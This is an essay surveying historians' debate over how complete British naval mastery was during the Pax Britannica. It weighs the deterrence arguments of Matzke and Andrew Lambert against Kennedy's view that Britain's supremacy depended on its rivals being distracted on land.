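# How complete was British naval mastery? Historians on the limits of the Pax Britannica

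## The image of the Pax Britannica and what "mastery" can mean

The Pax Britannica, Latin for "British peace", is the usual name for the relative peace among the great powers between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Britain had the world's largest navy throughout those years, and people have often credited the navy with the peace. Stamper (2022), in *Britain's Imperial Century*, gives the popular account, in which victory over Napoleon left Britain without a serious rival and its navy remained "largely unchallenged for the rest of the century".

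Historians question the popular picture of Victorian Britain as a superpower, mighty in empire and unchallengeable in industry. Rodger (2024), in *The Price of Victory*, the last volume of a naval history of Britain, argues that little of it was true in 1815. Britain was then about equal in military strength to Austria, Prussia and Russia, its partners against Napoleon. Its economy depended more on trade than on industry, and its ministers tried hard to avoid acquiring colonies. It did have by far the largest fleet, and the argument ever since has been about how much that fleet could do.

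### The fleet at Spithead, 1897

On 26 June 1897 the Prince of Wales boarded the royal yacht at Portsmouth to inspect the navy at Spithead, the anchorage between Portsmouth and the Isle of Wight. The review marked Queen Victoria's Diamond Jubilee, the sixtieth year of her reign, but she was too frail to attend. According to the Royal Collection Trust's *The Naval Review at Spithead, 26 June 1897*, 165 British warships lay there in four lines, each five miles long. The Royal Museums Greenwich's *In Honour of our Queen*, a description of a painting of the scene, counts 21 battleships among them and identifies a Russian and an American cruiser near the yacht. Every ship played "God Save the Queen" as the Prince passed.

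A week later, on 3 July, the Spectator's leading article *The Spithead Review* boasted that the fleet could have beaten "any navy or combination of navies" that an enemy might send against it "within the next six months". Boff (2024), in *When Britannia ceased to rule the waves*, a review of Rodger's book for the same magazine, quotes the line without the six-month limit. The limit matters because the article was a plea as well as a celebration. Its writer warned that Britain was strong at sea "for the moment" and might soon have more ships than sailors to man them. Three weeks later the magazine printed Rudyard Kipling's poem "Recessional", in which the navies melt away and yesterday's pomp goes the way of Nineveh and Tyre.

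The boast can be checked against Watson's *Year of the Diamond Jubilee Naval Review*, which sets an Admiralty list of British ships beside a rough count of foreign ones. Excluding old ironclads and coast defence ships, France and Russia had ten battleships each, so the 21 at Spithead outnumbered the two together by one. But six of the 21 were second-class ships, some designed 25 years earlier. Italy had another ten, so a league of all three would have had more battleships than the review, though Italy was then allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary and unlikely to join one. The French and Russian battleships were also dispersed, with nine of France's ten in the Mediterranean and Russia's ten split between the Baltic and the Black Sea, so they would have had to unite before they could fight as one fleet.

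Britain also had more ships elsewhere. The Spectator wrote proudly that the navy had not weakened a single foreign post for the review. That was nearly right. A few ships had come home for it, but eleven first-class battleships were listed in the Mediterranean and China that January, and Watson marks none of them as present at Spithead.

### Ships and tasks, 1815 to 1914

After Waterloo, Britain kept a fleet of wooden sailing ships. The largest, called ships of the line, carried heavy guns on two or three decks and fought together in a line. Frigates were smaller and faster; they scouted, and they protected or hunted merchant ships. The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, planned for 100 ships of the line and 160 frigates. Rodger judges that this was enough to match France and Russia combined, the one alliance that Lord Castlereagh, the Foreign Secretary, thought really formidable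 in 1818. Most of these ships lay in reserve without crews. Fewer than 23,000 men were serving in 1817, and the Admiralty expected to need a year to raise the 100,000 or so that a great war would require.

For the next three decades the other important navies were the French and the Russian, while the American navy was a distant worry. Congress authorised nine ships of the line in 1816, but construction was very slow. In 1827 a British, French and Russian force destroyed an Ottoman fleet at Navarino in Greece, fighting under sail much as Nelson had.

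Steam then changed the calculation, because a steamer could cross the Channel whatever the wind. By 1849 Britain and France were starting something like a race to build steam-driven ships of the line. Armoured warships first fought in October 1855, during the Crimean War, when "floating batteries" bombarded the Russian fort of Kinburn on the Black Sea. France launched the first seagoing ironclad, the *Gloire*, in 1859, and Britain launched the *Warrior* the year after. Over the following decades the ironclad lost its sails and grew into the steel battleship, while the cruiser, a fast, long-range steamer, took over the frigate's work. Lawrence's *The Emergence of the Modern Warship* points out that the first warships of Victoria's reign were much like Nelson's *Victory*, but that armour, guns and engines had all changed beyond recognition by the end of it.

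The last of the great changes was the self-propelled torpedo, which came into service in the 1870s and gave a small, cheap boat some chance of sinking a battleship. Navies built torpedo boats, then destroyers to catch them, then submarines, and called these craft collectively the flotilla. Britain also faced more rivals. Italy and Germany, both unified by 1871, acquired fleets, the United States rebuilt its own, and Japan became a rival as well. France and Russia formed their alliance between 1891 and 1894, and Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Costs kept rising. Boff notes that HMS *Dreadnought*, the most powerful battleship of 1906, cost eight times as much as the *Warrior*. In 1914 Britain went to war alongside France and Russia, the two powers against which it had measured its fleet for most of the century.

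The navy's first duty was to protect Britain from invasion and keep its ports open to merchant ships. But its main fleet spent the nineteenth century in the Mediterranean. Rodger explains that it was stationed there because the worst threats tended to arise in the region, other powers noticed British ships there, and the fleet could still get back to the Channel in an emergency. Farther away, squadrons guarded trade, surveyed coasts and chased pirates and slavers.

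These duties competed for the same men. In 1844, during a crisis with France, the Prime Minister, Sir Robert Peel, found that the navy had seven ships of the line in commission, only one of them in the Mediterranean. He had not realised that since 1839 about 6,000 men, enough for eight more such ships, had gone to duties such as anti-slavery patrols and anti-piracy work.

### Command of the sea and sea denial

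Command of the sea, or sea control, is the ability to use the sea for one's own trade and troops while stopping an enemy from doing so. The British historian and strategist Julian Corbett gave the classic account in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911). He argued that a navy cannot conquer the sea as an army conquers land, because nobody can own the high seas, shut neutrals out of them or feed an army from them. The sea offers only passage, so command of it means only control of the routes along which goods and soldiers move.

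Command is therefore a matter of degree. It may cover all the sea routes or only some, and last for a season or a whole war. When one side loses command, the other does not automatically gain it. Corbett thought that in wartime neither side normally has command of the sea.

Cruisers controlled the trade routes, since only they were fast and numerous enough to stop enemy merchantmen and protect friendly ones. The battleships' job was to prevent an enemy's heavy ships from driving the cruisers off. This division of labour worked well until the flotilla acquired the torpedo. British tradition held that the battle fleet belonged off the enemy's coast, but Corbett observed that this was now where the enemy would most like to see it. The battleships needed a screen of cruisers, which left fewer cruisers for the trade routes.

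Sea denial is the less demanding aim of stopping an enemy from using a stretch of sea without being able to use it oneself. A minefield across a strait, for example, closes the passage to the enemy without opening it to the side that laid the mines. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Maritime Power* (2026), the current British doctrine, gives a recent example. At the start of the 2022 war in Ukraine, Russia had around 80 warships in the Black Sea and Ukraine had almost no navy. Russia blockaded the Ukrainian ports and freely fired missiles at the coast. Then two missiles from the shore sank the Russian flagship, the *Moskva*, and attacks by missiles and uncrewed boats continued until about a third of the Russian fleet was out of action and most of the rest had withdrawn to the eastern side. Ukraine got its grain ships moving again, but it had not won command in the full sense, because it had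 no fleet to carry an army and still had to guard against the remaining Russian ships.

A strong navy may therefore lose the use of some waters to an enemy that could never beat it in battle. The torpedo raised that possibility for Britain from the 1870s.

### Four claims in one word

"Mastery" runs together at least four claims about Britain, and a person may accept one and reject the next.

The narrowest meaning of mastery is that the navy could defeat any likely enemy fleet. The Spectator claimed this in 1897, and the evidence for it is ships, guns, crews and training. Planners after 1815 had France and Russia in mind as likely enemies, not the whole world. The claim also depends on Britain having time to mobilise. Boff draws from Rodger the lesson that deterrence rested less on the ships Britain had on show than on its power to mobilise ships and industry better than its rivals. If so,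 Peel's seven ships of the line are less alarming than they sound, provided the crisis gave enough warning to man the others.

The claim that the navy could protect the home islands and British trade goes further. A fleet that wins every battle may still fail to protect every merchant ship. Corbett recalls that even after Admiral Hawke broke the French fleet at Quiberon Bay in 1759, the enemy took a transport between Cork and Portsmouth and a merchantman from the India trade within sight of Cornwall. He did not count such losses against British command of the sea, because they could not affect the outcome of the war, though a shipowner might have applied a stricter test.

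Invasion was the greater fear. In the 1840s Lord Palmerston, the Foreign Secretary, declared that steam had thrown a bridge across the Channel and that France could land 20,000 to 30,000 men after a single night's passage. Rodger counters that in 1854 the French army needed many months and a great deal of British help before it could sail for the Crimea. The comparison is rough, since the Crimea is much farther away than Kent, but it suggests that embarking an army was far harder than the alarmists supposed.

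The navy's ability to force a great power to change its policy was limited because ships cannot operate inland. They can blockade ports, seize cargoes, bombard forts and carry soldiers, but how much this hurts an enemy depends on how much it relies on the sea. Corbett, who had no wish to belittle sea power, admitted that it worked "in a far less coercive manner" against a continental state than occupation did, and that the great continental powers could dismiss the threat of a British invasion unless Britain had allies. The Ottomans lost seventeen of their twenty large ships at Navarino, but according to Rodger, Greek independence was secured by a Russian army within forty miles of Constantinople, the outcome the British government had most wanted to avoid.

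The most ambitious claim is that naval strength made Britain a hegemon, a state that can order world politics by setting rules which others follow. The campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a fair test of this claim, since Britain wanted a new rule and used its navy to get one. At its peak in 1845, the campaign took about 13 per cent of the navy's men and money. Yet by Rodger's figures, British warships caught only about one Atlantic slaver in five and freed about one slave in sixteen, largely because other governments would not let them search ships under their flags in peacetime. Britain used force against Brazil and Lagos but not against the United States. Still, one slaving nation after another gave way, partly because of British pressure and partly because of opinion at home, and by 1857 Cuba and the United States were the only large markets left for slaves shipped from Africa.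 Britain eventually got most of the rule it wanted, but this took about half a century and great expense, and the navy was only part of the reason.

Historians often seem to contradict one another when they are making different claims. British supremacy may look beyond doubt to a historian counting battleships and hollow to one asking what those battleships could do to Russia, and both may be right. Andrew Lambert and Rebecca Berens Matzke are the leading defenders of the view that this supremacy was real. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), argued that it depended on conditions on land that did not last. Barry Gough, in a history of the Pax, treats the peace as "a hoped-for state of affairs" supported by the navy, and Rodger's book is the newest full survey. For the last decade before 1914, the main historians are Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, who revised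 the accepted account of Admiral Sir John Fisher's reforms, and Matthew Seligmann, who has called for new approaches to the period. Little of this work is well known outside universities. McGrath (2014), a retired American naval officer, admits in *Pax Britannica*, his review of Matzke's *Deterrence through Strength* (2011), that he had built much of his thinking about deterrence on the British peace and learned only from Matzke's reply to the doubters that anyone had seriously questioned it.

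## The case that British supremacy was real

Ross (2012), reviewing Matzke's *Deterrence through Strength*, writes that the critics Matzke answered questioned whether the Pax Britannica was as peaceful as its name suggests, and whether British power was the main reason for what peace there was. Defenders of British supremacy mostly concede the first point. Yeates (2026), in an admiring review of Andrew Lambert's *No More Napoleons* (2025), describes constant war scares, colonial campaigns and several limited wars between great powers. But no general war broke out for 99 years, and Matzke and Andrew Lambert both think British sea power did much to prevent one.

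Their argument depends on deterrence, which Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign policy institute, defines as holding force in reserve so that an adversary decides not to act. Its opposite, "compellence", means threatening an adversary until it does something, in order to change the existing state of affairs rather than protect it. Britain made both kinds of threat.

### Matzke's three crises, 1838 to 1846

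According to Nofi's *Book Review* of her work, Matzke starts from the premise that what did not happen matters more to a study of deterrence than what did. She then examines three crises from an eight-year period.

In North America, Britain and the United States disputed the borders of Maine and Oregon, and Americans were helping rebels in Canada. Kurtz, in *The Undeclared War between Britain and America, Part 1*, describes how Canadian militia crossed the Niagara River one night in December 1837 to find the *Caroline*, an old steamer that had been running guns from the American bank. According to McGrath, Britain responded to these quarrels by strengthening its naval forces on the Great Lakes and off the Pacific coast. Britain hardly needed to state the larger threat, that it could blockade or attack the big American commercial ports. Members of the administration and Congress knew this,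 and their navy was small and mostly abroad protecting merchants. The two governments settled the Maine border in 1842 and divided Oregon in 1846. Matzke counts this as a success for deterrence, since Britain kept the territory it considered vital, gained a naval base and avoided a war that would have hurt profitable trade. But both settlements were compromises, and Britain gave ground too.

Deterrence failed in China. Old agreements with the East India Company had largely kept the Royal Navy out of the South China Sea, and the Daoguang Emperor had little idea of what it could do and did not fear it. Britain got its way only by fighting the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, supplying its forces thousands of miles from home. Matzke's explanation, that the emperor was not deterred because he did not know the navy's strength, is plausible. It makes China a rough comparison for the other two cases,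 which involved the same navy. It is also convenient, because it allows Matzke to keep the theory despite its clearest failure. But China fought Britain again between 1856 and 1860, when it knew the British navy much better.

In the Syrian crisis of 1839 to 1841, Britain made both kinds of threat, using force against Egypt and warning France to keep out. Egyptian forces were threatening Ottoman control of the Levant, and France sympathised with Egypt. British warships, with little help from the other European powers, supported the Ottoman troops ashore and helped defeat the Egyptians at Acre. Palmerston remarked that the French could as soon conquer the moon as oppose Britain in the Mediterranean, and France did not fight. Officials in Washington took note of Acre, and Matzke argues that it made them more willing to compromise over their own borders a few years later.

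The most common objection to the book is that eight years are too few to represent a century. McGrath replies that Matzke also discusses the Black Sea campaign of 1854, the squadron that Disraeli sent to Constantinople in 1878 and American caution over the *Trent* affair during the Civil War. These are useful illustrations, but she studies them less closely than the three crises. Those crises all came before the ironclad, German unification and the growth of American industry, so they are good evidence about the 1840s but much weaker evidence about the 1890s.

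### How a small peacetime fleet could deter

In 1844, in the middle of Matzke's period, Peel discovered that he had only seven ships of the line in commission. If the navy was deterring France and the United States in those years, it was doing so with something other than the ships at sea, and Matzke points to reserves, shipbuilding capacity and sound finances. Andrew Lambert (1998) explains the process in more detail in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, a study of how Britain responded to the ironclads of the French emperor Napoleon III.

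Britain usually let France introduce new types of warship first. Each new type made older ships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than anyone else, so it had little reason to hurry. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, finds that France was usually the innovator in the Anglo-French rivalry. Andrew Lambert thinks Britain allowed this deliberately. By March 1858 the Admiralty had its own design for an ironclad frigate, but it did not want to start a race and expected to outbuild France if it had to.

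Waiting was safe only if the Admiralty knew what the French were doing. British attachés in Paris sent home regular reports, and London obtained detailed drawings of France's new warships. The French made no effort to hide the ships, because Napoleon III wanted to impress Britain into supporting his plans for Europe.

Britain also had to get through the months when France was ahead. The first French ironclads were best suited to attacking dockyards, which Britain needed to repair and enlarge its fleet. Palmerston, now Prime Minister, therefore persuaded Parliament to borrow money for forts around the naval bases. Little of the work was complete when he died in 1865, but Andrew Lambert argues that the decision to pay for it had already shown France that Britain was determined.

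The shipyards could then catch up, because private firms could build iron hulls in almost any number and the royal dockyards had unfinished wooden battleships that could be fitted with armour. One of these, the *Royal Oak*, was ready in 1863, two years before the first ship of the French class it was supposed to counter.

Britain's ships in reserve were also part of the threat. The navy kept about 200 gunboats, most of them in reserve at Portsmouth, and a fleet of wooden battleships that could replace the first fleet if it suffered heavy losses. Between 1861 and 1865 the Admiralty halved its Channel and Mediterranean fleets while larger forces served in distant waters. Andrew Lambert concludes that the reserve, not the squadrons at sea, deterred other powers in Europe.

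A deterrent also requires a believable plan for using it, and the British plan was to destroy Cherbourg, the major French naval base across the Channel. Gunboats and mortar vessels would bombard it from a distance, armoured ships would attack particular forts at close range, and the battle fleet would complete the destruction. Andrew Lambert writes in History Today that army engineers practised capturing and destroying a dockyard every year near Chatham. When Napoleon III invited British dignitaries to admire Cherbourg in 1858, some of them used the visit to refine the plan, and Queen Victoria sketched the defences.

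Outside Europe the navy relied on its bases. Andrew Lambert (2016), in *Two Hundred Years of Anglo-American Relations, 1782-2012*, lists the places Admiral Fisher called the "strategic keys", including Gibraltar, Malta, Cape Town and Singapore. Ships could refit in dry docks there without returning to Britain, and British-built submarine telegraph cables let London move them as a crisis developed.

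Britain could raise the money for all this quickly. In 1859 William Gladstone, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, increased income tax from five to nine pence in the pound to cover a £5 million deficit caused by higher defence spending. Boff describes the longer process as a virtuous circle in which the navy protected trade, and the profits of trade paid for the navy and helped to drive the industry that equipped it.

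By the end of 1862 a new gun had pierced a target built like the side of the *Warrior*, and warships were changing so fast that a fleet kept in reserve would not stay useful for long. Andrew Lambert accepts that Britain could never again rely on long-term reserve fleets as its deterrent. Britain then depended more on its shipyards and credit. Battleships took years to build, so it needed more warning of a challenge than it had needed in the days of the wooden fleet.

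### Design or luck, 1860 to 1890

Andrew Lambert nevertheless extends his case to the years from 1860 to 1890. In *Economic Power, Technological Advantage, and Imperial Strength*, an article for the International Journal of Naval History, he observes that Britain greatly enlarged its empire and trade in this period and avoided war with every other major power, all on "low and falling defence estimates". He calls this "neither accidental, nor fortunate" and attributes it to a coherent strategy that took account of British commerce, new technology and the vast area that Britain might have to defend.

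The estimates were "low" only relative to what Britain obtained, which was a growing empire and no great war. They were falling from a peak, since by his own earlier account sea power was expensive between 1859 and 1865, and even Gladstone's cautious foreign policy in the early 1870s did not bring them back to their level before the Crimean War.

It is harder to settle whether this supremacy came from a deliberate policy. In early 1861 the naval members of the Admiralty board wanted ten new ironclads and ten conversions immediately. Palmerston, the Prime Minister, supported them, Gladstone drafted a letter of resignation, and the Duke of Somerset, the First Lord, insisted on waiting until the *Warrior* had been to sea. Waiting turned out well, but Palmerston had at first opposed it. In defence of Andrew Lambert's view, even Gladstone wanted to keep naval dominance in European waters and only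 thought it could cost less. Ministers who shared that aim may have produced a consistent policy even while they fought over every budget.

John Darwin, a historian of the British Empire, writes by contrast in *Towards 'The Sceptre of the World'* that the Victorian imperial system emerged "by default not from design". But he is describing the empire as a whole, and a government could plan its shipbuilding carefully while acquiring colonies haphazardly.

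### Managing Europe from offshore

*No More Napoleons* makes the bolder claim that Britain managed the European balance of power for most of the century. Andrew Lambert starts with Britain's debt in 1815, when Lord Liverpool, the Prime Minister, believed that staying ready for war would bankrupt the country. Britain therefore needed a Europe it could safely leave alone. That meant keeping any strong rival out of Belgium, especially Antwerp and the Scheldt estuary, where Napoleon had based a fleet that threatened England.

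Andrew Lambert calls Britain's plan for resisting a new French attack the "Wellington system", after the duke who won at Waterloo. Britain would ally with Austria, Prussia and Russia, send a small army to join theirs, and use the navy to control the Channel and blockade France. In 1839 the five great powers guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty, which gave Britain a legal claim to their help. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Gladstone, the Prime Minister, mobilised troops and ships to secure Antwerp and warned both sides that invading Belgium would mean war with Britain. Neither invaded. Lambert thinks the politicians of 1914 forgot this tradition, since they sent the army to fight alongside the French and let Antwerp fall.

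Political scientists call such a policy offshore balancing, in which a state helps keep the continental powers in balance without stationing a large army among them. Andrew Lambert describes it as a "strategy of relative weakness" rather than domination, in a phrase that Barritt and Bosbotinis (2025) quote in their enthusiastic review of *No More Napoleons*. Elsewhere he adds that sea power worked only while larger states could not, or would not, build navies big enough to beat Britain's.

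Goodlad (2025), also reviewing *No More Napoleons*, doubts that Britain ever had enough soldiers to tip the balance against a determined continental power. During the crisis over Schleswig-Holstein in 1864, the Prussian leader Otto von Bismarck joked that if a British army landed on the Baltic coast, he would have the police arrest it. Andrew Lambert's system partly meets this objection, because the army was never supposed to fight alone. In 1840, Wellington would have taken about 25,000 men to the continent to join much larger allied forces. But the system could achieve little without such allies, and in 1864 Britain had none that were willing to fight.

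Goodlad also doubts Andrew Lambert's view that Wellington did not really fear a French invasion and encouraged the alarm to get a trained militia. Goodlad asks why, if so, Wellington also campaigned for coastal forts on a far larger scale than those Palmerston later built.

Jeremy Black (2025), in a book review republished by StrategyPage, objects that Andrew Lambert exaggerates the navy's role and plays down the differences between governments. He suggests that continuity was easier to find because Liverpool and Wellington were in public life for so long. He also complains that the book rushes from 1870 to 1914, and Goodlad counts fewer than 30 pages on those decades. The gap is serious because those were the years in which France allied with Russia and Germany built its fleet. Andrew Lambert does allow for change, calling offshore balancing "a process, not a conclusion", in which old rivals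 could become allies. But the book makes a much better case for the period before 1870 than for the whole century in its subtitle.

### A war that never came

Matzke and Andrew Lambert both rely on wars that did not happen, so their case is hard to prove. A rival that stayed at peace may have feared the navy, or it may never have wanted to fight. British papers cannot settle the matter because they record only what British ministers intended and believed. The best evidence would be a rival's own papers showing that its leaders wanted to act but decided against it because of the British fleet. If those papers contained no plan to act, the navy probably had nothing to deter.

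Nofi writes that Matzke examines how the public and the government in France and the United States responded to the prospect of war, and he finds the result very convincing. But fear of the navy could have been only one reason for restraint. Flashnick's study of Anglo-American crises gives three reasons why the Americans never went beyond bluster: naval inferiority, sectional tensions at home, and a sense of cultural kinship with Britain.

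Andrew Lambert argues that fear of British naval power dominated American strategic thinking for ninety years after the War of 1812, and he points to heavy American spending on coast defences. That spending is good evidence that the United States feared attack, but weaker evidence that it gave up any plan of its own, such as an invasion of Canada. Lambert also writes that the disputes between 1815 and 1861 "were never so serious" that diplomacy could not resolve them, so there may not have been much to deter.

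His evidence on France is more telling, although he follows British ministers' letters much more closely than French ones. In 1860 France ordered a new group of floating batteries to defend its own harbours. It would need these only if Britain commanded the sea, so the French were apparently planning for that. He adds that Édouard Thouvenel, who became foreign minister that year, was convinced that Britain would either fight or form a coalition against France. This looks like real deterrence, but of a limited kind. Andrew Lambert does not believe that Napoleon III meant to invade. Britain deterred an attempt to bully it into supporting French policy.

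Howard Fuller, a historian of the mid-Victorian navy, thinks it improper to explain British naval dominance with an idea of deterrence that comes from twentieth-century nuclear weapons. In *Iron Lion or Paper Tiger* (2015), he calls British naval intervention in the American Civil War a myth. Although the word "deterrence" may be modern, the idea was already present in 1861, when Palmerston recommended converting old ships to ironclads as a means of "averting and preventing a war".

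Historians have offered at least three explanations for France's decision not to fight in the crisis of 1840. Matzke credits the British fleet in the Mediterranean with keeping France out of the war over Syria. Andrew Lambert writes in *No More Napoleons* that Wellington's name was enough to deter a French attack across the Rhine, after the King of Prussia had asked the duke to command his armies. He also notes in his 1998 article that the German powers had used the crisis to advance their own interests, and that France had to expect them to do so again in any later war with Britain. France had to consider both British ships and German soldiers, and its decision not to fight does not show which worried it more.

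## The case that supremacy depended on rivals' distraction on land

In 1840, Austria and Prussia paid, for their own reasons, for the German soldiers who worried France. Britain benefited because France could not put its whole strength into a war at sea. Paul Kennedy, a British historian at Yale, made this kind of help, which Britain did not have to pay for, central to his account of the nineteenth century. In *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), he rejected the idea that the British were natural sailors, and instead tied their fortunes at sea to their economic growth. He also argued that mastery after 1815 was cheap because the continental powers were exhausted, watching one another, or spending their money on armies.

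### Why trouble on land made the navy cheap

Exhaustion mattered most in the first years of peace. France had been at war almost continuously since 1792. It owed the victors 700 million francs, and their troops occupied part of the country until 1818. Its government was therefore unlikely to start a naval race, so Britain could lay up most of its ships without much risk.

The continental powers long remained suspicious of one another. A state that lost a war on land could lose provinces or its government, whereas one defeated at sea would usually lose trade and colonies, so continental states tended to fund their armies before their fleets. Before quarrelling with Britain, they also had to consider what their neighbours would do while their forces were busy. The Admiralty wanted a fleet that could match France and Russia together, but for most of the century those two had little wish to fight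 side by side, and from 1854 to 1856 they were at war with each other. Britain had no threatening neighbours on land, so it could keep a small army and spend a larger share of its money on the navy.

Britain had already fought without this help in the American War of Independence. France entered the war in 1778 with no fighting on its frontiers, Spain followed in 1779, and by the end of 1780 Britain was also at war with the Dutch. No great power on the continent took Britain's side. In 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from rescuing the British army at Yorktown. Britain was also trying to put down a rebellion across an ocean, so French ships were not the only cause of its defeat. But the war supports Kennedy's general point, because France was a much more dangerous naval enemy when it had no continental war to fight.

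Kennedy attributed British supremacy to industry as well as to rivals' troubles. In a later essay, *The sea and seapower within the international system* (2017), he likens Britain's position at sea to the dominance of the Roman Empire, but adds that the Industrial Revolution strengthened it only briefly before producing rival navies. Both advantages are temporary, but a rival's distraction can end sooner than an industrial lead. A new ally can relieve a country of much of its fear of a neighbour within a few years, as the Dual Alliance did for France in the 1890s, while steelworks and shipyards take longer to build.

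Rodger's *The Price of Victory* puts more weight on economics. According to Boff, the book's most important lesson is Britain's "lack of competition". France and Russia caused occasional scares, but only a unified Germany and a reunited United States had economies that could sustain a military threat. This differs from the distraction argument, which implies that rivals could have competed if their neighbours had left them alone, because a country that was too poor could not have competed for long even in perfect security. France and Russia could compete for a while. Rodger describes an arms race with both of them after the Naval Defence Act of 1889, which committed Britain to a navy stronger than the next two combined.

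He also describes how little the Admiralty had thought about using its fleet. In 1888 a long-serving member of its board was asked about strategy and replied that what the navy did in a war "would depend very much on what your enemy did". Perhaps the Admiralty could be so vague only because it had no pressing enemy.

Andrew Lambert also thinks British sea power depended on larger states not building rival fleets. He attributes much of their restraint to British deterrence, while Kennedy attributes more of it to conditions in Europe.

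### A "naval vacuum"?

Russell Weigley, an American military historian, judged British naval power during the American Civil War more harshly. In a passage that Fuller quotes with approval, Weigley wrote in *A Great Civil War* (2000) that Palmerston's navy "retained the appearance of maritime supremacy" mainly because it existed in a "naval vacuum". Its only serious rival was France, whose challenges Weigley called "half-hearted and sporadic".

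Fuller's own evidence fits Weigley's phrase badly. Fuller writes that France was Palmerston's biggest strategic worry in these years and that the French had more ironclads than the British until 1864. Britain was not sailing in a vacuum if its nearest rival was ahead in the newest type of warship. Weigley is more persuasive if he means that no rival was ready to fight, because Napoleon III built ships without apparently wanting a war with Britain. But then British supremacy depended on the emperor's intentions as well as on any shortage of French ships.

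Britain had distractions too. Fuller lists British wars in Iran, India, China, New Zealand, West Africa and Japan between 1856 and 1865, and Palmerston also sent squadrons to pressure Spain, France and Naples. These commitments scattered the fleet and used money that might have gone on ships or fortifying bases. Kennedy's explanation therefore requires that other powers were busier than Britain, or busy with things that took them further from the sea.

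### What continental wars did to the French navy

France is a good test of the argument because it was Britain's chief naval rival for most of the century and had repeated troubles on land. If these troubles kept it from competing at sea, its naval effort should have fallen after each one, but it fell after only some of them.

The revolution of February 1848 overthrew the French monarchy, and the new republic cut naval spending. But only weeks earlier a French dockyard had laid down the *Napoléon*, the first ship of the line designed from the start for steam, and it continued the work and had the ship afloat by 1850. The revolution spared Britain some competition in the number of ships but did not stop the shift to steam, which threatened its old fleet.

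The war of 1859 is harder to reconcile with Kennedy's argument. That spring Napoleon III took more than 100,000 men into northern Italy and fought Austria, one of the great land powers of Europe. The *Gloire* was under construction at Toulon throughout the campaign, and France launched it in November. A year later the French government ordered ten more seagoing ironclads in a single programme. The navy probably suffered so little because the war was short and France won it. Victory brought France Savoy and Nice and weakened Austria, so the emperor had less to fear on land than before.

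Prussia's seven-week defeat of Austria in 1866 suddenly gave France a formidable neighbour, but it came too late to have given Britain its lead in ironclads by drawing French money away from them. The decisive battle, Königgrätz, took place on 3 July. On 23 August Admiral Robert Spencer Robinson, who was in charge of British warship design, counted 19 first-class British ironclads against 16 French, according to a report that Fuller cites. The lead was not comfortable, since Robinson thought four of the British ships inferior to any four of the French. But ironclads took years to build, so Britain must have ordered the ships that overtook the French well before anyone knew that Prussia would win.

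Other French campaigns may have done more to help Britain catch up. Napoleon III was trying to turn Mexico into a client state and was conquering territory in Indochina, and both efforts used men, money and ships. But these were overseas expeditions of the kind Britain often undertook, so they are poor evidence that fear of its neighbours kept France away from the sea.

Kennedy's argument works much better for the war of 1870–71. France began the war with a fleet many times the size of Prussia's but found little use for its ships. The government gave up a planned landing on the German coast because the army needed the troops, and it sent sailors and naval guns to defend the forts around Paris. Under the peace treaty, France lost Alsace and part of Lorraine and had to pay Germany five billion francs (about £200 million), roughly twenty times what Britain spent on its navy in a year. France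 then had to rebuild its army and fortify a new frontier, and it cut the naval budget to help pay for this.

France's defeat in 1870 weakened one of Britain's naval rivals, but it also removed a safeguard against Russia in the Black Sea. The Treaty of Paris had forbidden Russia to keep a fleet there after the Crimean War. France had been one of the main powers upholding the ban, and in October 1870, with the French army beaten, Russia announced that it would no longer obey it.

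The German threat also did not permanently keep France from competing at sea. In 1889 Germany was at least as strong as it had been in 1871, and France had not yet allied with Russia, but Parliament still thought the French and Russian fleets dangerous enough to justify the Naval Defence Act. Rodger also attributes the Act to public alarm about invasion, so it is imperfect evidence of how much France was building, but an arms race did follow.

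The French episodes support a narrower version of Kennedy's argument. France's heavy defeat on land gave Britain some easy years after 1871, and revolution gave it a little relief after 1848, but a victorious French land war gave it none. In the 1860s Britain overtook France chiefly by building faster, as Andrew Lambert maintains, not because fear of Prussia made the French neglect their fleet.

### Whether other powers felt threatened

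Kennedy assumes that the continental powers would have challenged Britain if they had been free to do so. Two American political scientists, Jack Levy and William Thompson, doubt that most of them had much reason to. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), they ask whether great powers form alliances against the strongest sea power in the way they often do against the strongest land power. They began with the United States after the Cold War. Many scholars thought balance of power theory predicted a coalition against such a strong country, and were puzzled that none had formed.

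Levy and Thompson's explanation begins with governments' fear of invasion. A large army can cross a frontier, seize territory and depose a ruler, while a navy can do much less of this to another great power. The leading sea powers also usually kept small armies and were more interested in markets than in their neighbours' land. Other states might resent the terms of trade, but Levy and Thompson think such resentment is mild compared with the fear of invasion. To illustrate the difference, they quote Norman Angell, the British writer on war and economics, who wrote in 1915 that "'marinism' does not encroach on social and political freedom and militarism does". Angell was hardly neutral, since he was writing during a war against Germany.

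Levy and Thompson compared how concentrated naval power was over the last five centuries with how often the great powers combined against its leading holder, and how large those coalitions were. They made the same comparison for land power in Europe. They found that coalitions were common against a dominant land power in Europe but much rarer against a dominant sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, hostile coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

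This pattern is a serious problem for the view that Britain's lead must have provoked the rest of Europe and that only Europe's quarrels saved Britain from a general league. But it does not show that no state feared Britain. A very strong navy might face few hostile coalitions because it deterred them, and a state might have joined Britain out of caution. The pattern also partly reflects distraction on land. Levy and Thompson themselves say that states often joined the leading sea power to get help against a dominant land power or an old rival. A Prussian government that wanted British support against France was both unafraid of the British navy and preoccupied with its western frontier.

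In a 2011 exchange in *International Security*, David Blagden, a British scholar of international relations, objected that Levy and Thompson had confused a country's geographic position with its choice of forces. Britain was an island as well as a naval power. Any army it sent abroad had to cross water, so it would have seemed less threatening than a land neighbour even if it had kept more soldiers. On this view, Britain's preference for ships over soldiers mattered less than it seems.

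The Dutch Republic offers a partial check, because in the seventeenth century it was the leading sea power but also had land frontiers. England and France attacked it together in 1672. This favours Blagden, since it is what one would expect if being an island protects a sea power from hostile coalitions. But Levy and Thompson also hold that sea powers threaten one another more than they threaten land powers, which would account for England's part in the attack. France's part is harder for them to explain. One war cannot decide the matter, and there have been too few leading sea powers in five centuries to offer many better comparisons.

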